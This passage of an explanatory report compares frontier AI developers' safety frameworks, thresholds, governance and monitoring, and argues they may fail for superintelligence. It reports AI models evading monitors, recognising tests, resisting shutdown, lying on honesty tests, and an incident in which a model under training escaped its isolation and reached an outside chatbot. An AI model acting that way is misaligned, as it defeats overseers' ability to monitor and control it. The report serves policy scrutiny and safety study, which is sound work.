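If the SAG decides the model is at High, Larkfield also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the protections against it, how well they work, and the risk that remains. If the risk is a malicious user, Larkfield might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitors would catch the person in time, or that only vetted people have access. If the risk is a misaligned model, Larkfield might argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values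 or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do damage. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or reject the safeguards as insufficient and propose something better.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can release the model against the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The same person appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a release, so directors who object may have to act quickly.

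The SAG and the chief executive both judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no figure for "sufficiently". It lists pages of possible safeguards, which OpenAI calls illustrative. A company under pressure to release a model could accept weak safeguards and still believe it had complied. In OpenAI's defence, a fixed list would soon be out of date, and Anthropic gave up its own fixed list because it was too rigid. OpenAI also requires its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, which is more disciplined than relying on a general impression of safety. However, the public has to take much of this on trust, because OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes.

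### The competitor clause

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another leading developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that area of capability, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
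- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

A sensible argument for such a clause is that if anyone can get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request and inconveniences legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the field that OpenAI cannot control.

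These conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI's safeguards only have to be better than those of the developer that released the unsafe system, so if that developer has almost none, poor ones could be enough. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it gets easier to meet as more companies release dangerous models. Once one company has released a model that can teach people to poison others, a second such model adds less danger, and a third adds less again. Several companies could each truthfully report a small increase in risk even if their combined effect was large. OpenAI also left out METR's requirement that a company try every alternative first.

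OpenAI's clause still compares well with Anthropic's current policy because it puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. The company must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards, while Anthropic has no duty to delay.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployed models. This is a routine part of the review, and OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging it publicly. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without any public notice from OpenAI.

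### The framework written for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap but use different definitions and have different consequences.

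| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Biology and cyber | High and Critical thresholds | Tier 2 is close to High and Tier 3 to Critical; Tier 1 covers weaker abilities |
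| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Included, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | No category of its own; several Research Categories deal with parts of it | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation of people | Excluded | Included, without tiers |
| Highest level | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No automatic halt; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
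| Competitor clause | Yes | No |

The laws made OpenAI cover more harms than its own framework does. Its legal framework includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier, although OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand. The legal framework also sets a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's own, at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for economic damage.

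The tiers for loss of control are new. At Tier 2, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitors that read its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control, which may make it hard for OpenAI to tell when a model has reached this tier.

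OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that California law requires. Its strictest commitment, the promise to halt at Critical, is in the Preparedness Framework, so that promise probably has weaker legal footing. A court might still read the two documents together, because OpenAI describes them as parts of one set of practices.

### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

Newspapers reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. It intended to involve outside organisations but gave no date.

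On 28 September OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. On 16 November Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI as testing models under the existing Preparedness Framework. In Version 2, OpenAI also promises to review the text at least once a year and "potentially" update it. A review was therefore due by April 2026, but OpenAI could have done one and changed nothing.

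It is also unclear who now does OpenAI's preparedness work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in July and described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. If the report is right, OpenAI is claiming to have reorganised the work rather than abandoned it.

The framework gives formal duties to the SAG, the chief executive and the board, but none to the Preparedness team, so closing the team would not in itself breach the framework. The SAG still had a role in the system that OpenAI described in November. But the quality of its advice depends on the reports it receives, which in turn depend on specialists who design the tests and try to break the safeguards. The SAG's survival does not show that OpenAI still has as many of these specialists, or that they are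 as independent as before.

### Safety cases before training continues

Version 2 focuses on the point just before a model's release, but the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. The practices OpenAI has added since then mostly concern models the public cannot yet use.

The August changes dealt with monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored the uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The Next Web reports that the model that escaped had no such monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word)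 and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

In September OpenAI went further and proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

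Requiring safety cases is potentially a bigger change than adding a new threshold. Under version 2, OpenAI can train a model freely until there is evidence that it is dangerous, whereas a safety case would require evidence that the model is safe enough before training continues. However, saying that safety cases "should be required" doesn't set a standard or give anyone the power to enforce it. OpenAI does seem to be applying the idea. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company accepts that safety cases will slow its releases.

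On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, the research group Transluce, will see some of the documentation. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### The three-stage system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (the company's own use of the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

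| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation, and monitoring of all the model's output |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and monitorability, misuse filters, and monitoring of all output |
| External deployment | The tools and data of the people and organisations that use it | Further alignment tests, misuse filters, outside testing of the most capable models, and investigation of suspicious accounts |

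Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to supervise than one that does not. OpenAI tests monitorability before it lets staff use a model outside an isolated environment. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave.

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model gains access to the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its AI, and safety depends much more on the model behaving well. Version 2 requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at the High cyber level, but has no general review between research and use by staff. Under the new system, the SAG may examine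 decisions at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

The post also describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. The output also stops if the Control Room fails.

An incident on 20 September suggests that deciding to stop a model may take longer than stopping it. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, that was well beyond the 30 minutes the company had allowed in August. A 35-second switch would not have helped much, because someone must first decide to use it.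 OpenAI's other change is more useful here because the system now stops the work automatically, without waiting for an investigation to finish, if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

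## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers promise?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but none has a rule as plain as OpenAI's commitment to halt at the Critical level. All three revised their frameworks between April and June 2026. Google added lower warning levels and stronger security. Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest level with "Develop with Mitigations", and xAI removed the numerical limits that had distinguished its framework from the others.

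### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April. Rijo (2026) was still describing its main features in late September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*.

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Three CCLs concern misuse:

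- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to do the same.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, again adding expected harm on a severe scale.

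Two more of Google's critical capability levels (CCLs) cover the automation of AI research. Google measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI, it gives no figure for what counts as "severe" harm.

Google's manipulation level is unusual because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially. Testing for it seems hard, since an experiment can show that a chatbot changes opinions but not that those changes would together cause a disaster.

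Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight.

Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to test how close a model is to each critical capability level (CCL). Testers give the model tools and extra computing power. Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment, so Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

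If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, it can instead move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but a company could also do it because it is in a hurry. Google does not promise to announce such a change.

Google carries out the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have gained abilities that could undermine the original judgement. It may skip the assessment when releasing a model to a small group of trusted testers, provided the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level (CCL).

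### Security and deployment measures

Google treats model theft and misuse of a released model as separate problems. It recommends "Security Level 2+" against theft for all three misuse CCLs. This level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second of RAND's five levels, through measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic's ASL-3 security, by contrast, no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders.

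Google's reasons for stopping at this level are stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. The people a model would help most with biological weapons probably couldn't steal it. For cyberattacks, Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. This reasoning depends heavily on defenders adapting in time.

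To prevent misuse, Google develops and tests safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, then estimates the risk that remains. A model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) also needs a safety case. An internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Google considers narrow releases less risky than broad ones. In September 2026, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

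For the misuse levels, these deployment measures apply only to releases outside Google. The company can keep training a model that has reached the weapons CCL, and let its staff use it, without first taking these measures. It considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient.

The security condition applies to further development, so in principle Google should not keep training a model whose weights are poorly protected. But it does not explicitly promise to stop, and it can decide that weaker security than it recommends is adequate.

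Google identifies the body that makes these decisions only as "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new capability levels and stronger security but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair because outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for its commercial success.

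### How rivals affect Google's decisions

Google considers other companies' models in its ordinary risk assessment rather than in a separate competitor clause. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. It may also accept security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, or if it believes the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

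Suppose a developer called Larkfield follows Google's framework and has a model past the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons. Outside testers get past its safeguards in one of every ten attempts, and Larkfield's reviewers refuse to release the model. A month later, a competitor publishes an equally capable model that answers almost anything. Larkfield's safeguards are no better, but its reviewers can now approve the release because it would add less danger.

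OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using its competitor clause. Google's approach requires no announcement, so it is closer to OpenAI's "baseline risk" rule.

Google also uses inconsistent baselines. It decides whether a model has reached a misuse CCL by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but decides whether to release it by comparing it with the models already available. The first baseline is fixed, which guarantees a review but not a stricter decision about release.

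### Meta's outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is version 2 of a document first published in February 2025. Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent, because it expects these to change less than AI models' abilities do. It then works backwards to what a model would have to do for them to happen.

One catastrophic outcome in Meta's framework is that AI finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss. In the corresponding threat scenario, the flaws would take human experts at least a month to find, and an AI does the work at much lower cost or in much less time. Meta tests whether a model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs, because the scenario would require that ability.

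Meta's framework covers three outcomes for cyberattacks and three for chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 adds two for loss of control, in which people can no longer evaluate a system before using it or monitor it in operation. Meta also discusses nuclear weapons and AI-controlled machinery, such as swarms of drones, but considers the tests for these too immature to set thresholds.

Some tests have numerical thresholds. For two of the cyber outcomes, Meta begins with simple hacking exercises and measures how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If that rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and does not deploy it before completing harder tests. This threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because a model that solves an exercise on only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the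 attempts are independent.

Meta's example standard for biological safeguards is easier to meet. On the BioTIER test, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely 80% of the time, and 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests under attack. Someone trying to build a weapon would be likely to use such methods. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them.

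At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model, and either can decide whether it needs more work or is ready to deploy. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so this is not an independent check. But Meta names the people responsible and promises to publish the evidence and reasoning behind each release in a preparedness report.

### When Meta would stop, or withhold the weights

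Meta rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It rates a model "critical" if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. "Substantially contribute" means being a material factor. This is a lower bar than "uniquely enable", the test in Meta's first framework, so more models are likely to count as dangerous.

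Meta softened its response at the same time. In an earlier version of the framework, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk. Version 2 changes "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold, and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high threshold.

Under the new text, Meta will continue developing a critical model only if it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", so it must still stop if it has none. But Meta now presumes that work will continue and sets conditions for it.

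Two details make the promise less firm. The summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than "moderate or lower". Meta also promises to protect the weights of critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't apply to models at the high level.

Meta also writes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to interact with the model. If this is right, Meta would have to pause work on such a model until it found another way to reduce the danger.

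Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the framework's standards apply to both open and closed models. Meta has no separate rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It assumes that anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to see how capable it could become. The risk must still be moderate or lower after safeguards. Since retraining can remove refusals, a high-risk model could hardly meet this limit unless Meta had also removed the dangerous knowledge.

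### xAI's missing numbers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to set limits that anybody could check. In a version last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that asks questions neutrally and then puts the model under pressure to lie. If the answers conflict, the model has probably said something it does not believe.

MASK is a useful test of honesty, but xAI used it to set its limit for loss of control. A good score doesn't show that a model would accept being shut down or refrain from disabling a monitor, and xAI acknowledged that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The limit was also very generous, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on an earlier version with the same limit, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic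 misalignment.

xAI did not treat the limit as binding either. A week after publishing that earlier version, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

Another, much stricter limit required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But users can try again, and at a 5% success rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

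xAI's current framework, in effect since 30 June (xAI, 2026), contains neither limit. xAI will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a safety margin. The framework mentions risk tiers and thresholds but gives no values for them, and it doesn't name the person or body that decides.

Dropping a poor measure isn't necessarily a loss, but the published numerical limit let outsiders notice when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. Nobody outside xAI could tell whether a model had failed to meet a standard of "acceptable".

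Other parts of the new text are stronger. xAI now lists harmful manipulation among its main risks and says its security should withstand state-sponsored hackers. It also takes cyber risk more seriously. In December it wrote that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June it considered frontier models capable of giving attackers meaningful help and had added filters and monitoring.

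### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others

Microsoft updated its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026 and expects to revise it significantly again. The company rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In the version METR compared in December 2025, a model was rated high risk for weapons if it gave meaningful help to someone with a science education who wanted to develop a known threat, and critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill.

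The other companies in METR's comparison differ most in whether they would halt development as well as deployment. Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had conditions for halting both. Amazon and South Korea's Naver had conditions only for halting deployment. Amazon sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Nvidia and Magic had conditions for halting development but not deployment. Cohere had no conditions for halting development or deployment. Nvidia set no capability thresholds, and its risk categories depend partly on what a model is for and how autonomously it works. Its list of harms includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, which is more ordinary than most of the others.

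### What Chinese developers have published

None of the twelve developers with frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison was Chinese. Z.ai promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index that predates Nvidia's framework, lists Z.ai and two other Chinese companies, Minimax and 01.AI, among the signatories that had not published one. The index does not list DeepSeek or Alibaba as Seoul signatories.

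Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have made separate AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul commitments, according to a Carnegie Endowment article described in METR's index. Outsiders can't tell from these commitments at what point DeepSeek or Alibaba would withhold a model.

Developers with no published thresholds can also affect companies that have frameworks. If one of them releases a dangerous model with few safeguards, Google can take that model into account when it decides whether its own release would add to the risk.

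### The five main frameworks compared

| Company | Version and date | Risks covered | Form of threshold | Who decides | Does the text ever require a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | Written descriptions of abilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but only for highly capable models, and depending on rivals |
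| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels, described in words | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels, described in words | An unnamed "governance function" | No explicit halt to development; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
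| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Outcomes and threat scenarios, with some example scores | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, by implication, if safeguards cannot make a critical model safe enough |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | "Acceptable" risk, with no published figures | Not named | Yes, by implication, if xAI judges the risk unacceptable |

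## Could these frameworks handle superintelligence?

These frameworks probably couldn't handle superintelligence as they stand. The leading companies treat the automation of AI research, the most likely route to superintelligence, as a danger, and OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model can do that research without people. But the companies rely on tests and monitoring to detect such a model in time, and both will probably become less reliable as models improve. None of the companies has specified adequate safeguards for a system much more capable than its overseers.

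### Where superintelligence comes into the documents

The companies rarely mention superintelligence by name. OpenAI comes close in its Frontier Governance Framework, where the highest tier for loss of control describes a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". Otherwise, the companies address superintelligence indirectly, through thresholds for AI that does AI research. Such AI could start a loop of recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

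| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it | Record and monitor critical AI development; do ambitious security research; assess alignment systematically; get better at finding ways past its own safeguards; report on all this, subject to outside review |
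| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls of a High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard |
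| Google, acceleration (2025 wording) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use; stronger security for the weights |
| Google, automation (2025 wording) | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost | The same, with stronger security again |

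Anthropic's threshold comes earlier than OpenAI's Critical level and has milder consequences. OpenAI's example of reaching Critical is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 made in four weeks, which implies that the same jump would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that had doubled that pace would need about ten weeks. It could already have met Anthropic's definition, but under OpenAI's framework it could continue development unless it also had a superhuman research agent.

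OpenAI requires only better security at its High level. It regards this level as a time to prepare, and says that by then it should have made "significant progress" on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. OpenAI doesn't specify how much progress, so a company that had made very little could continue until it reached Critical.

The doubling test fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. METR (2026) criticised the company's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The test covers this case because the pace of research may double while people are still doing much of the work.

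Google's acceleration level may also matter soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Early signs don't mean Google has reached the level, but "substantially faster" has no fixed meaning, so Google has a lot of freedom in deciding when it has.

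### Provisions on loss of control

The companies' rules on models that people may be unable to control are less developed than their rules on weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, or acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI calls its three tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and even reaching the top tier does not trigger a halt. The framework applies to purely internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

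The Preparedness Framework has Research Categories for several of these abilities. If a model at the High or Critical level is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require evidence that the safeguards would still work. If a model could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, OpenAI may make this a Tracked Category. It might then be setting thresholds for an ability that a model already had.

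Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its sabotage threshold, which commits the company only to describing the risk and how it monitors that risk. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In 2025, Google planned to monitor a model's written reasoning automatically once the model could get around basic oversight. It acknowledged that a model able to reason effectively in ways nobody could monitor might need other safeguards, which researchers were still developing. Version 3.1 of its framework sets a Tracked Capability Level for the ability to get around basic oversight, which provides an earlier warning but not those other safeguards.

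### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic defines the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. Zinner explains that Anthropic compares the pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

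This is a much harder test than doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with this result. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

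Even if the staff were right, progress might not be 12 times as fast. Suppose a research project at Larkfield takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about three days, but the experiments still take five weeks, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment* comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks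 into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had published lower estimates. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, but Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling due to AI. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR also had results from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

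The estimate depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than on messier work. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

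| | Anthropic's threshold | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2, observed or expected | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Compared with | The expected pace without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace without it | Anthropic's actual pace before October 2025 |
| Share due to AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration |
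| Outlook | Further acceleration must seem likely | No significant bottleneck found for the next 12 months, with low confidence |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline should already include much of these models' effect. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

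The different baselines matter more than the gap between 1.9 and 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase over the old rate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of 1.6, well short of doubling it. For AI to have doubled the pace, METR would have had to measure about 2.7, near the top of its interval. These calculations depend heavily on METR's 80% figure, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

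People who had seen much of the evidence still disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that it "has already been crossed". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August Risk Report, put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

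The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has observed a doubling that meets its definition, though it is probably close to one. Anthropic formally settled the question by declaring the threshold met in its November filing. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the future models behind this forecast, or state how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Outsiders can't check the determination either, because the material Anthropic had METR leave out included forecasts for future models.

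Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, which would have come too late. According to Rodriguez, it had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor everything in its AI development, by the time it reached this threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met, which should mean that either these measures are ready or it is behind its own schedule.

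### The argument that the frameworks will fail

The Anthropic case concerns AI that mostly assists researchers. The argument that safety frameworks will fail for superintelligence has five premises:

1. A capable model can recognise when someone is testing it.
2. Monitoring becomes less reliable as models become more capable.
3. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them.
4. A company can pass a threshold between one assessment and the next.
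5. Nobody has specified adequate safeguards for the highest level.

If all five are true, a developer could have a superintelligent system before recognising the danger, or recognise the danger without having adequate ways to protect people. The frameworks would therefore be unreliable, although the developer might still get lucky or the superintelligence might turn out to be well behaved.

### What tests and monitors can miss

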